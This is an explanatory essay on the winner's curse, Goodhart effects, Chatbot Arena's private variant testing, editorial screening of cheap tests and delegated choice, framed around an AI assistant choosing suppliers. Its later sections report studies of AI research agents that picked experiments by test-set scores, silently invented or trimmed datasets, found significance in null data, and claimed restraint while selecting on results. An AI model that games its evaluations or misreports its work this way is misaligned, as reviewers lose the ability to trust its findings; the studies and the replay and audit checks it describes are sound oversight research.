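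A careful buyer would admit she is unsure of her prior. Senn works out how this affects the estimate in a second version of the drug example. Chemists often test a family of similar compounds. The whole family may be promising or useless, so each compound's result is evidence about the others. Suppose the error variance is 0.5 and the best compound measures 3, while the others average 1. If the compounds were unrelated, the estimate for the best one would be 2, however many others there were. If they all have the same true effect, the estimate is 1.6 with one other compound, 1.3 with four others and 1.0 with ninety-nine. If compounds within the family differ widely, the estimate can rise slightly above 2, because an average of 1 for the others suggests the family is better than expected.

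The assistant has all the scores, so it can estimate the pool's average and spread and base the correction on those estimates. Mudd and colleagues (2026) developed a correction of this general kind in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*. They report that it outperformed existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. The buyer can't estimate the pool's average and spread from a page about one firm.

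If she knows N, though, she can learn something about the pool from the winning score. Suppose the firm scored 3.5. On her usual assumptions (mean 0, both standard deviations 1), that is about the average for the best of a hundred firms, but the best of ten would score that high only about 6 percent of the time. So if the assistant examined only ten firms, she has reason to question her assumptions. The table shows what she should conclude if, before seeing the score, she considers her usual assumptions and one alternative equally likely.

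| The alternative she has in mind | Estimated value if N = 10 | Estimated value if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Every supplier is worth one point more than she assumed | 2.13 | 1.83 |
| The assistant adds one point to every score | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| The errors have a standard deviation of 2 | 1.00 | 1.73 |

The narrower search raises the reviewer's estimate in the second row and lowers it in the third and fourth. She therefore can't assume that wider searches always call for more scepticism. If she mainly doubts the scoring, a very high score from a handful of options can be more suspicious than the same score from a wide search.

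Errors may also differ between firms. A rating based on four customer reviews is much less reliable than one based on four hundred. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for half the firms in the pool and 2 for the other half. A firm that scores 4 then has about a 98 percent chance of belonging to the half with larger errors, so an assistant that searches widely and picks the top score will nearly always choose a firm from that half.

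Here the assistant has to adjust the scores for reliability before it ranks the firms. A badly measured firm with a score of 3 has an estimated value of 0.6, and a well-measured firm with a score of 2 has one of 1.6. If the assistant ranks by raw score, it presents only the first firm. The buyer can correct that firm's score if she knows how few reviews it rests on, but she can't choose the second firm, because she never heard of it. She should ask the assistant whether it adjusted the scores before it chose.

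### Faults that the reviewer has not modelled

Some errors differ in kind from ordinary noise. The assistant might read a defect rate per thousand as a rate per hundred, or credit a firm with the reviews of another company of the same name. Suppose an error like this adds 10 points to the score of one firm in a thousand. The chance that a pool of N firms contains at least one such firm is 1 − 0.999<sup>N</sup>.

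| Search width, N | Chance that at least one examined firm has the fault | Winner's average true value | The same, without any faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0 | 2.3 |

A faulty firm almost always wins, because the best honest score in a thousand averages only 4.6. Apart from the fault, it is an ordinary firm, worth about zero on average. So extending the search from a hundred firms to a thousand makes the average winner worse. (With far wider searches the average rises again, because the assistant then has many faulty firms to choose among and takes the best-scoring of those.)

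A buyer who has never thought of such a fault sees a score of about 10, halves it and expects a supplier worth 5. If her model included the fault at the right rate, she would see that any score above about 6.4 is more likely to come from the fault than from an honest evaluation, and she would expect a firm that scored 7 to be worse than average. N would again be irrelevant, because the argument about independence works for any distribution of errors, as long as she has the right one.

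Nobody can list every fault in advance, so in practice the reviewer can use N to judge how many chances a rare fault had to reach her. She can mostly ignore a fault that affects one firm in a thousand after a search of ten firms, but after a search of a thousand she should check how the assistant arrived at the score before she relies on it. A score of 10 at least stands out on this scale, whereas a fault worth two or three points would be much harder to notice.

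The reviewer can also have someone score the firm again. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, the second score is unbiased however many firms the assistant examined, because the assistant did not use that score to choose the firm. She could get such a score by having a sample batch from the factory tested, but running the same program on the same misread file would repeat the error.

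### Heavy-tailed errors

When values and errors are both normally distributed, a high score suggests both a high value and a large error, so a wider search tends to find better options. This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much less likely than one of 5 that a score of 10 most likely comes from a value of about 5 and an error of about 5. Other distributions have heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are less rare. Suppose the probability of an error greater than x is 1/x³, while values remain normal. An error above 10 then occurs once in a thousand options, while a value above 5 together with an error above 5 occurs about once in 440 million, so nearly every option that scores 10 will have an ordinary value and an enormous error.

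*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this in general form. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper writes the score as V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. Two of its theorems cover what happens to the average true value of all options that score at least t as t rises without limit.

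- If the error is heavy-tailed, and the tail of the values is sufficiently lighter, then E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V]. Options with extremely high scores are worth no more, on average, than options picked at random.
- If large errors become rare fast enough, as normal errors do, and there is no upper limit on how good an option can be, then E[V | V + X ≥ t] grows without limit.

"Heavy-tailed" here means roughly that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. As Kwa and colleagues remark, a satisficer could be described as choosing at random among the options that score above a threshold, so setting a very high threshold gives no protection. The result also applies to the best of N options, because the winning score keeps rising as N grows. However, it holds in the limit, and a search of moderate width can still be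 worthwhile.

The second theorem requires independence as well as light tails. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors are normal or zero and average zero at every level of value. True values have a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. An option can score 6 because it is worth 6, which happens about once in a billion. Among options worth between −1 and 1, roughly two in a thousand have an error large enough to lift their score to 6. As the score rises, the average true value of the options that reach it falls back to zero. The housings market could work like this if the assistant had plenty of evidence about the best and worst firms and very little about the ones in between.

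Kwa and colleagues tested whether errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed in practice by examining two reward models, programs trained to score text by how well people would like it. The scores of 16,000 passages written by a language model looked approximately normal, though the scores of random strings of text were ambiguous for one of the two reward models. This is some evidence that the errors are light-tailed, but errors are harder to observe than scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, however, had found in 2023 that optimizing hard against small reward models eventually lowered true value, which independent light-tailed errors wouldn't cause. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and value were not independent. If so, a reviewer of AI output has more reason to worry about dependence than about heavy tails, and she couldn't detect dependence from a histogram of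 scores.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site uses these votes to estimate a score for each model, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time. Developers can test unreleased versions under anonymous labels, so a developer can try many variants and release the one that did best without the public knowing how many others it tried. The developer is then the searcher, and anyone who chooses a model from the leaderboard is in the reviewer's position.

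Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the site using records of about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. To count private variants, they sampled contests between January and March 2025 and identified the developer of each anonymous model. They attributed 10 to Google and 27 to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

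Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, so they estimated the benefit in two other ways. First, they simulated variants scattered around an average score of 1,200. The paper reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of roughly 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and roughly 50 points from testing 20 in another. Second, they experimented on the site itself by entering the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model that differed slightly in their strengths. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

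Arena, as the site's operator now calls itself, replied that the simulation's results depended on a spread that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The criticism is fair because the gain from picking the highest of N scores is proportional to how widely the scores are spread. Arena also objected, correctly, that the two scores of the identical model were within each other's margins of error, but a developer who publishes the better of two noisy scores benefits from that noise. The margins in the experiment were about 21 points either way. If they are the usual 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. Arena estimated about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expected this to shrink as new votes came in. Both figures are well below 100, and the number of votes behind each score could explain most of the difference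 between them.

Meta's variants were presumably not identical, so part of any gain would have been real. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is good, and in the normal case above, half the winner's lead is true value. The audit shows that Meta could select among at least 27 variants. It can't show how much too high any published score was, because that would require the rejected variants' scores.

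The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public response didn't address cherry-picking. He added that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well a developer was doing overall. A company that gets one strong model out of thirty is less impressive than a company that gets one out of two, even if the released models are equally good.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants each developer could test at once, for example to three. In its reply, Arena instead proposed that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. It adopted a broader rule, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Since September 18, 2025, the leaderboard has labelled the score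 of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after its public release. Arena's policy, as updated on April 30, 2026, keeps this label and still lets developers test several private variants. It allows the results to be shared privately with the developer and does not require anyone to publish the number of variants.

Votes cast after the release work like the buyer's sample batch. Nobody used these votes to select the model, so the optimizer's curse doesn't affect them, and a reader of the leaderboard can use them without knowing N. How much they help depends on what Arena does with the older votes. If it combines 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after, an initial overstatement of 11 points falls to between 6 and 7.

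New votes can't correct an error that the new voters share with the old ones. If visitors tend to prefer a certain style of answer whether or not it is more useful, a developer that tests many variants will tend to pick one with that style, and later visitors will prefer it too. Singh and colleagues found something similar when they trained a model on data from the site. Its win rate on a test of Arena-style requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the test used a fixed set of 500 requests and an AI judge, so the result did not show how human voters on the site would respond.

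## Evidence selected from many unreported analyses

A searcher can also look through many analyses of a single claim and report only the favorable ones. Suppose the page about the supplier says the supplier's housings crack less often than the ones the company buys now, and supports this with three comparisons. For each comparison, the assistant had to choose which customers' records to use, which years to cover, what counts as a crack and how to adjust for the heat of the pumps. With three reasonable options for each of these four choices, it could have made the comparison in 81 ways. All three reported comparisons may be accurate, but the buyer doesn't know how the other 78 came out or whether the assistant ran them.

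Journal editors also judge results without seeing every analysis behind them. A researcher who reports that a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment usually adds robustness checks, which repeat the analysis with other data, methods or assumptions to see whether the result holds up, but the researcher decides which checks to show. When each check took days of work, few people could run hundreds and show only the best. AI agents that write and run code have made this easy.

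### How three favourable tests lose their value

Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, works out what an editor in this position should believe. The model runs as follows.

1. Before anyone runs a test, the claim is true with probability π.
2. Everyone agrees on a finite set of reasonable tests. Each comes out favourable with probability β if the claim is true (the test's power) and with probability α if it is false (the false-positive rate). Apart from their shared dependence on whether the claim is true, the results are independent.
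3. The researcher runs n of the tests, sees the results and submits any selection of them.
4. The editor publishes if the claim is likely enough to be true, given what the researcher submitted. If publishing a false claim does ℓ times as much harm as publishing a true one does good, "likely enough" means a probability of at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ).

Suppose one claim in ten is true, tests have a false-positive rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent, and a journal requires three favourable tests. A favourable result is then 16 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. If the researcher ran only three tests and all were favourable, the odds that the claim is true rise from 1 to 9 to about 455 to 1, a probability of 99.8 percent. An editor who forgets that the researcher searched through many tests will assign this probability to any three favourable ones.

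But a researcher who ran n tests can submit three favourable ones whenever at least three came out favourable. Let A₁ be the probability of that if the claim is true, and A₀ the probability if it is false. The editor should believe the claim with probability

πA₁ / (πA₁ + (1 − π)A₀)

| Tests run, n | True claims with at least three favourable results | False claims with at least three favourable results | Probability that the claim is true |
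|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 1.2% | 91% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 7.5% | 60% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 46% | 19% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 88% | 11% |

The editor sees the same three favourable tests in every row. In the last row they provide almost no evidence, because nearly any claim, true or false, will yield three favourable results in a hundred attempts. Sekeres proves that under any fixed requirement, the probability that the claim is true falls back to the prior, here 10 percent, as the number of attempts n grows. If only ten reasonable tests exist, though, the probability can't fall below 91 percent, so a fixed requirement may still work well where there are few ways to do the analysis.

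A reviewer who sees evidence selected from many analyses needs to know how many were run, because each unreported test is also evidence for or against the claim she is reviewing. This differs from choosing a supplier, where a buyer with the right prior and the winner's score can ignore how many suppliers were considered.

### When a missing result counts as bad news

A sceptical buyer might reason that the assistant would have shown the other comparisons if they had been favourable. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose the buyer knows that the assistant had one strength test done, with a result anywhere from 0 to 100, all equally likely. The assistant is trying to get the order approved, and it can withhold the result but can't falsify it. If the page omits the result, she might first assume it was 50, the average. But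 the assistant would have shown anything above 50, so a missing result must be below 50, or 25 on average. The assistant would then show a 30 rather than let her assume 25. Her estimate keeps falling in this way until the assistant gains nothing by withholding any result, and she can treat a missing one as the worst possible.

This works only if the buyer knows that there was a test. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a sender who might have nothing to disclose can stay silent without confirming the worst. The buyer can't penalize silence as heavily, since some silent assistants have nothing to show. In the example, if there is a 10 percent chance that no test took place, an assistant does best to hide any result below about 24. If the chance is 50 percent, that threshold rises to about 41.

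Uncertainty about the number of tests has the same effect. If the buyer knows that the assistant ran 20 comparisons and would show her every favourable one, three favourable results imply 17 unfavourable ones. A true claim would have produced about 16 favourable results, so she can be practically certain that the claim is false. (The table gives 60 percent for a search of 20 because there the researcher needs only three favourable results and may be withholding others.) But if, as far as she knows, the assistant was equally likely to have run three comparisons or 20, the same three results leave the claim with a 49 percent chance of being true, so an assistant that ran 20 benefits from her uncertainty.

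Sekeres relates the screening model to this older work and to more recent models, including ones by Emeric Henry and Claudia Herresthal, in which the sender also decides how much evidence to gather. A sender who gathers evidence in private can hide both the bad results and the size of the search. In the Grossman–Milgrom argument, the receiver must know the size of the search to infer the bad results.

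### Asking for more favourable tests

When researchers can easily run many tests, an editor could require more favourable results. If they can run 100 tests, requiring 15 favourable ones brings the probability that the claim is true back to 99.9 percent, because a false claim reaches 15 only about once in 7,400 searches and a true one almost always does. The requirement remains effective as n grows, as long as the required share of favourable tests stays between α and β.

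*Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, an earlier paper by Nic Fishman and Sekeres, had reached this conclusion. As Sekeres describes it, if a journal can commit to a rule in advance, and the claim and possible tests are well enough defined, the journal has to demand more evidence as researchers' capacity to search grows. A blog post by dyb with the same title reports how the paper applied this to economics. An AI agent reproduced a paper's baseline analysis in 14 minutes, while the fastest human reanalysis in a set of 41 papers had taken 40 hours, so Fishman and Sekeres estimated that testing had become about 172 times faster. The median paper reported 50 regressions, but a journal would have to ask for about 7,000 to keep the share of false claims among accepted papers at 5 percent.

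Nobody could deliver or read 7,000 robustness checks, and according to dyb's post, Fishman and Sekeres use the figure to illustrate why counting checks no longer works. The figure rests on a single timing of one company's AI model and on about a hundred economics papers, nearly all of them observational. Comparing the model with the fastest human probably understates how much less time a reanalysis now takes, since the average human one took 13 days. The post also reports that setting a stricter threshold for each test works less well than requiring more tests to pass, because researchers respond to the stricter threshold by searching longer.

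*The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) raises a related worry about asking researchers for more. In its model, an editor who can't observe how good researchers are demands studies of wider scope, which stronger researchers find easier to produce. As research gets cheaper, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, so the editor must demand still wider scope and directs reviewers' time away from where it would do the most good. Past a certain point, cheaper research reduces the amount of verified knowledge. This would not happen if the editor could observe quality directly.

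### Letting the reviewer choose the tests

The buyer can instead pick some of the 81 comparisons at random and have the assistant run them. Sekeres calls the results audit evidence, to distinguish them from selected evidence, which the researcher chose after seeing the results. Each favourable audited test multiplies the odds that the claim is true by β/α, which is 16 in the example, and each unfavourable one by (1 − β)/(1 − α), or about 0.21.

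| Result of the random audit | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One test, favourable | 64% |
| Two tests, both favourable | 97% |
| Three tests, all favourable | 99.8% |
| Three tests, two favourable | 86% |

Three favourable audited tests again give a probability of 99.8 percent, however many tests the researcher ran beforehand, because nobody chose the audited tests for their results.

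A small audit rejects many true claims. If the editor wants to be at least 90 percent sure, all three tests must be favourable, which happens for only 51 percent of true claims. With ten random tests, five favourable results are enough, and 99.4 percent of true claims pass, compared with about 0.006 percent of false ones. Sekeres shows that both error rates shrink exponentially as the audit grows.

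The figures assume that the tests are independent, which Sekeres calls a failing of the analysis. Three comparisons that use the same faulty customer records may all be wrong together. If they always gave the same result, three favourable results would count as one, and the probability would be 64 percent.

If the assistant draws up the set of tests after seeing the results, it can leave out the comparisons that went badly, and a random draw from the rest would still be selected evidence. Sekeres therefore wants the set fixed before anyone knows the results, or by a procedure that the editor can audit. The set should be broad enough to include the choices a reasonable sceptic would try, and narrow enough that every test bears on the same claim. For example, a comparison of how housings fare in frost might do little to help the buyer judge a claim about hot pumps. The model also assumes that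 the set is finite. If new reasonable tests keep appearing as testing gets cheaper, the screening can fail even when the researcher has no say over the list.

Even a perfect audit of one claim can't correct for a search through many claims to find it. Suppose an editor runs all 20 tests in the agreed set and publishes if at least six are favourable. A false claim passes about once in 3,000 times. A researcher who tries 1,000 false claims has a 28 percent chance that at least one passes, and one who tries 10,000 has a 96 percent chance. The assistant could similarly check whether the firm's housings last longer, resist heat better, weigh less or arrive sooner, then write a page about whichever advantage the data supported.

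### AI research systems that saw the test results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this kind of selection in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research and write it up without human help. They invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes, so that the answer could not have been in the systems' training data.

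In machine learning, researchers fit a method on training data, compare versions on validation data, and keep a test set aside for a final measurement. Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal reward that included test set results. They favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when the training or validation results were weak. Because the systems selected experiments partly by test score, the reported test score no longer measured performance on fresh data.

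Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately picked flattering performance measures. When choosing among benchmarks (standard sets of problems for comparing methods), the systems tended to pick those where earlier methods had done well, or the first few on the list, and avoided ones that suited their own methods. However, they sometimes made up their own datasets, or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the paper.

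Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether research from these systems contained such flaws. Given only the finished paper, it was right 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing if flawed and sound cases were equally common. Given the logs of the research process and the code as well, it was right 74 percent of the time, a large improvement that still leaves about one case in four misjudged. Both systems date from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may not have the same flaws.

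### Replaying the agent

A reviewer can rerun an AI agent on different data to see whether it would have made different choices, which she can't do with a human researcher's week of work. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) uses such reruns to correct the results that agents report.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less. If an analyst fixes the analysis beforehand and there is no effect, the result will be significant 5 percent of the time. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four recent agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant one in 54 to 98 percent of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 percent and GPT-6.1-Sol at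 88 percent. An analyst who ran independent tests on such data and reported the best result would need about 15 tests to find significance 54 percent of the time, and about 76 to find it 98 percent of the time. Asking for a compelling finding invites selection, so a reviewer can't infer from these rates how often agents go wrong when asked to test one specified claim.

The correction has four steps.

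1. The agent analyses the full data and reports a p-value, p, from an analysis of its choosing.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's code on each. This separates the subsamples where the analysis gives a p-value of p or less from those where it gives a larger one.
3. The researcher restarts the agent on subsamples of both kinds, with the original prompt, and records how often it chooses the same analysis again. Call this share a₁ where the analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally, and a₀ where it looks less so.
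4. The corrected p-value is pa₁ / (pa₁ + (1 − p)a₀).

The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by the original one. Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03 and chooses the same analysis again on 60 percent of the favourable subsamples but 20 percent of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. The multiplier is about 2.8. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often in both groups, the multiplier would be 1 and the p-value would not change.

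Gunsilius and colleagues work through a case in which the exact answer is known. An agent has two analyses and reports the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, so a smaller p-value is more likely to be reported. With no real effect, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the agent reports the first analysis half the time. When it does, the probability that p is at most u is 2u − u². A test that should give a false alarm 5 percent of the time therefore gives one 9.75 percent of the time. Replacing p with 2p − p² restores the 5 percent rate. A reported 0.05 becomes 0.0975, and only a reported value below about 0.025 counts as significant.

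This correction requires only the effect of favourable results on the agent's choice, which replaying measures directly. It does not use the number of analyses the agent tried. In simulations, the procedure reduced the rate of false findings to about 5 percent.

It does depend on several assumptions, some of them demanding.

- The agent's p-value would have been valid, at least in large samples, if the researcher had fixed the analysis beforehand.
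- The data consist of independent units, such as separate people or firms, that the researcher can sample. Time series and maps fall outside the method.
- Favourable results affect the agent's choice about as strongly in the smaller samples as in the full data.
- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough for anyone to measure it. A prompt such as "find me something interesting" may lead to a different analysis every time.
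- The agent's code does what it should, and the agent describes its analyses truthfully and recognizes when two of them match.

Gunsilius and colleagues call the last of these "trust your agent". It covers which analysis the agent ran but not its account of why, and they also found agents that selected strongly on results while claiming not to. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Adjusting p-values for the number of analyses did not solve the problem either, because the results had also influenced which analyses the agents counted.

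The method assumes the prompt was fixed before anyone saw the data. If a researcher tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best outcome, replaying the agent can't detect that selection. For a reviewer who only wants a warning, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes two lighter checks that use reasonable perturbations to test whether an agent can tell signal from noise.

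### The same estimates, a different verdict

Another 2026 study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, seems at first to suggest the opposite. The researchers had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether higher immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 teams of human researchers had already studied using the same data. In 20 runs each, Claude Code produced 1,058 usable estimates and Codex 359, and most were broadly in line with the human ones.

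Agents prompted to adopt the outlook of a researcher opposed to immigration changed some of their methods, but their estimates and conclusions did not change overall. A second prompt explicitly instructed them to look for findings that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent. It did this by omitting the rule for turning estimates into a verdict (for example, that four of six estimates must be negative and significant) rather than adopting a looser one.

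Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias in their setting was in interpretation, not estimation. This is compatible with what Gunsilius and colleagues found, because Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates an agent produced, whereas a selection multiplier describes which one the agent reports. An agent could compute the same fifty estimates under two different prompts and still report a different one each time. Claude Code averaged 53 estimates per run, and about 19 percent of them were negative and significant, so a typical run contained roughly ten that seemed to support the hypothesis, more than the three needed to fill a table.

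The two studies also used different models and different tasks. The task in one was to produce a compelling finding, and in the other it was to test a named hypothesis. Together, they suggest that a reviewer learns much more from an agent's full set of estimates than from its verdict. With the estimates, she can apply a rule that she chose beforehand.

### Plans, multiverses and logs

Preregistration is one way to make hidden analyses visible. Researchers publicly commit to a claim and an analysis before they see the results, so an editor can compare the paper with the plan. Editors need to make this comparison because analysts don't always keep to their plans. In the immigration study, human teams ran 1.8 times as many analyses as their plans implied, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many.

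Preregistration does not stop journals from selecting among studies. If 20 teams each run one preregistered test of the same false claim, the chance that at least one gets a favourable result is 64 percent, and a reader who sees only that paper has no reason to be suspicious. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined about 100,000 articles from political science journals. Among those that used statistics, fewer than 2 percent reported only null findings in their abstracts. Using a simple model of publication, Briggs and colleagues estimate that a significant result is ten to a hundred times more likely to be published than a null one. Null results from preregistered studies and randomized experiments were more likely to be published, though this correlation may partly reflect which researchers preregister.

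A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable versions of an analysis and reports the spread of results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used AI agents to do this for 324 published papers. On average, 25 percent of the versions supported the paper's claim. Where the agents had reproduced a claim and could identify the paper's own version of the analysis, that version supported the claim 81 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for versions with one choice changed and 47 percent for versions with three or more changed. In 42 percent of cases, the papers did not discuss the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the claim.

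A reader can't tell from these results whether the researchers ran those versions and hid them or never thought of them. The shares would be expected to fall if researchers had picked favourable versions, but they could also fall because versions further from the original use less suitable data or answer a slightly different question. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* notes that a low share doesn't establish that a claim is false.

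Cheap testing helps the reviewer as well as the researcher. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a similar check of ten management papers cost $28 to $96 and took the agents about three hours per paper. At that price, an editor could run many of the missing analyses instead of asking for them. But all ten papers came with data and code that let the agents reproduce the main result, and an editor who has only the manuscript can't run such a check.

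Logs can record what happened during the search itself. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI research system whose code moves non-significant secondary analyses out of the manuscript but keeps them in the log. The statistical correction for running many tests must still count them, so dropping an analysis can't make the remaining ones look stronger. The system also rejects drafts that call a result the "first" of its kind, because a limited search can't support such a claim.

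An editor with this log knows n, the number needed for the first table, but only for that run. A researcher can run the system ten times and submit the best manuscript with a complete and accurate log of its run, and the log won't show the other nine.

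## Searchers whose interests differ from the reviewer's

A searcher's interests can affect which option it puts forward. A researcher who runs an AI system ten times and submits the best manuscript may care more about getting published than about whether the claim is true. If the assistant earns a commission from some suppliers of pump housings, it may find an excellent firm that pays nothing and send the buyer only a decent one that pays well. Every figure it sends her could be accurate, so correcting the score wouldn't help her.

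Economists call this problem delegation. In the basic models, the reviewer can only announce in advance which proposals she will approve. She cannot pay the searcher for a better one.

### Why a regulator might block a good merger

Armstrong and Vickers (2008), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, began with the question of why a competition regulator that cares about total welfare might use a consumer welfare standard. Under a total welfare standard, the regulator permits any merger whose combined effect on profits and consumers is positive. Under a consumer welfare standard, it permits only mergers that leave consumers no worse off. One possible reason to use the consumer standard is that the firm decides which merger to propose. Suppose the firm has two possible partners.

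| Partner | Gain in profit | Gain to consumers | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €100m | −€20m | €80m |
| B | €60m | €50m | €110m |

Both mergers pass the total welfare standard, so the firm proposes A. Only B passes the consumer standard, so under that standard the firm proposes B, and total welfare is €30m higher than with A. A regulator that wants to maximize total welfare therefore does better here by applying the consumer standard. But if A is the only possible partner, the consumer standard blocks a merger worth €80m.

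In the model, the reviewer can verify what the proposed project is worth to each side, but not how many other projects the searcher had or what they were worth. The published version, Armstrong and Vickers (2010), also considers payments to the searcher and more complex schemes.

### Ten projects or two

Suppose each project has one value to the reviewer and another to the searcher, both spread evenly between 0 and 1 and unrelated to each other. The searcher has found N projects and proposes its favourite among those the reviewer permits. If none qualifies, both get nothing. With a minimum of m, at least one project qualifies with probability 1 − m<sup>N</sup>, and the one the searcher proposes is worth (1 + m)/2 to the reviewer on average. She can therefore expect

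(1 − m<sup>N</sup>)(1 + m)/2

| Projects, N | No standard | Minimum of 0.73 | Best minimum | Result with the best minimum | Full sight of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

With ten projects, a minimum of 0.73 recovers most of what the reviewer loses by not seeing the pool. With the same minimum and only two projects, neither qualifies 53 percent of the time, and she would do better to approve whatever the searcher brings. The right minimum therefore depends on how many projects the searcher has examined, which she can't tell from the proposal. When searcher and reviewer want the same thing, the right stopping level doesn't depend on that number.

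The minimum lets her claim that the project is acceptable, but not that it is the best one examined. With ten projects and a minimum of 0.73, the project she approves is the best of the ten for her only about 46 percent of the time.

A minimum is even more useful when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. If the searcher always preferred the project that was worst for the reviewer, the reviewer would average 0.09 from ten projects with no minimum and about 0.78 with a minimum of 0.73.

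### A standard that depends on the searcher's gain

In this model, the reviewer can observe how much the searcher gains from its proposal, but a flat minimum does not depend on that gain. Armstrong and Vickers prove that the best rule permits a project if its value to the reviewer is at least r(u), a minimum that depends on the searcher's gain u.

For a reviewer who cares only about her own value, r(u) depends on what would happen if she forbade a project that just qualifies. The searcher would propose its next favourite among the permitted projects, if it had one. At the best standard, she is indifferent between allowing and forbidding the project, so r(u) equals the value she can expect from the searcher's next proposal. A searcher that proposes something of almost no use to itself has nothing else to offer, so she should accept anything of positive value to her. But if the searcher likes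 its proposal very much, it probably has other permitted projects, so she risks less by refusing it. For ten projects in the example above, the standard is as follows.

| Searcher's gain, u | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value the reviewer permits, r(u) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

This rule gives the buyer 0.85 on average, only slightly more than the 0.83 she gets from a flat minimum. Knowing the assistant's commission would help her a little, but much less than knowing roughly how many suppliers it could choose from.

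Armstrong and Vickers also show that, under fairly mild conditions, the reviewer should permit a smaller share of projects when the searcher has more of them, and a larger share when she puts more weight on the searcher's interests. In their examples, she should also permit more when projects that are good for the searcher tend to be good for her. In one merger example, consumer gains are spread evenly from −1 to 1, profit gains are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the number of possible mergers is random. If a firm has four possible mergers on average, a regulator that wants to maximize total welfare should apply exactly the consumer standard. If the average is lower, it should permit some mergers that harm consumers. If the average is higher, it should require a benefit to consumers that increases with the firm's gain.

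So far, we have assumed that the searcher already has its projects. If it has to look for them, a strict standard may discourage it from doing so. In a second model, Armstrong and Vickers let the searcher pay a cost C for each new project and continue until it finds one worth proposing. If the reviewer cares only about her own value, the standard now falls as the searcher's gain rises, because the prospect of a large gain keeps the searcher looking. Suppose values to the reviewer run from −1 to 1 and gains to the searcher from 0 to 1. If C is 0.3, the reviewer should demand at least 0.44 from a project that gives the searcher nothing, but accept a loss of up to 0.52 on one that gives it the maximum. If C is 0.01, she should demand at least 0.98 from the first project and 0.95 from the second.

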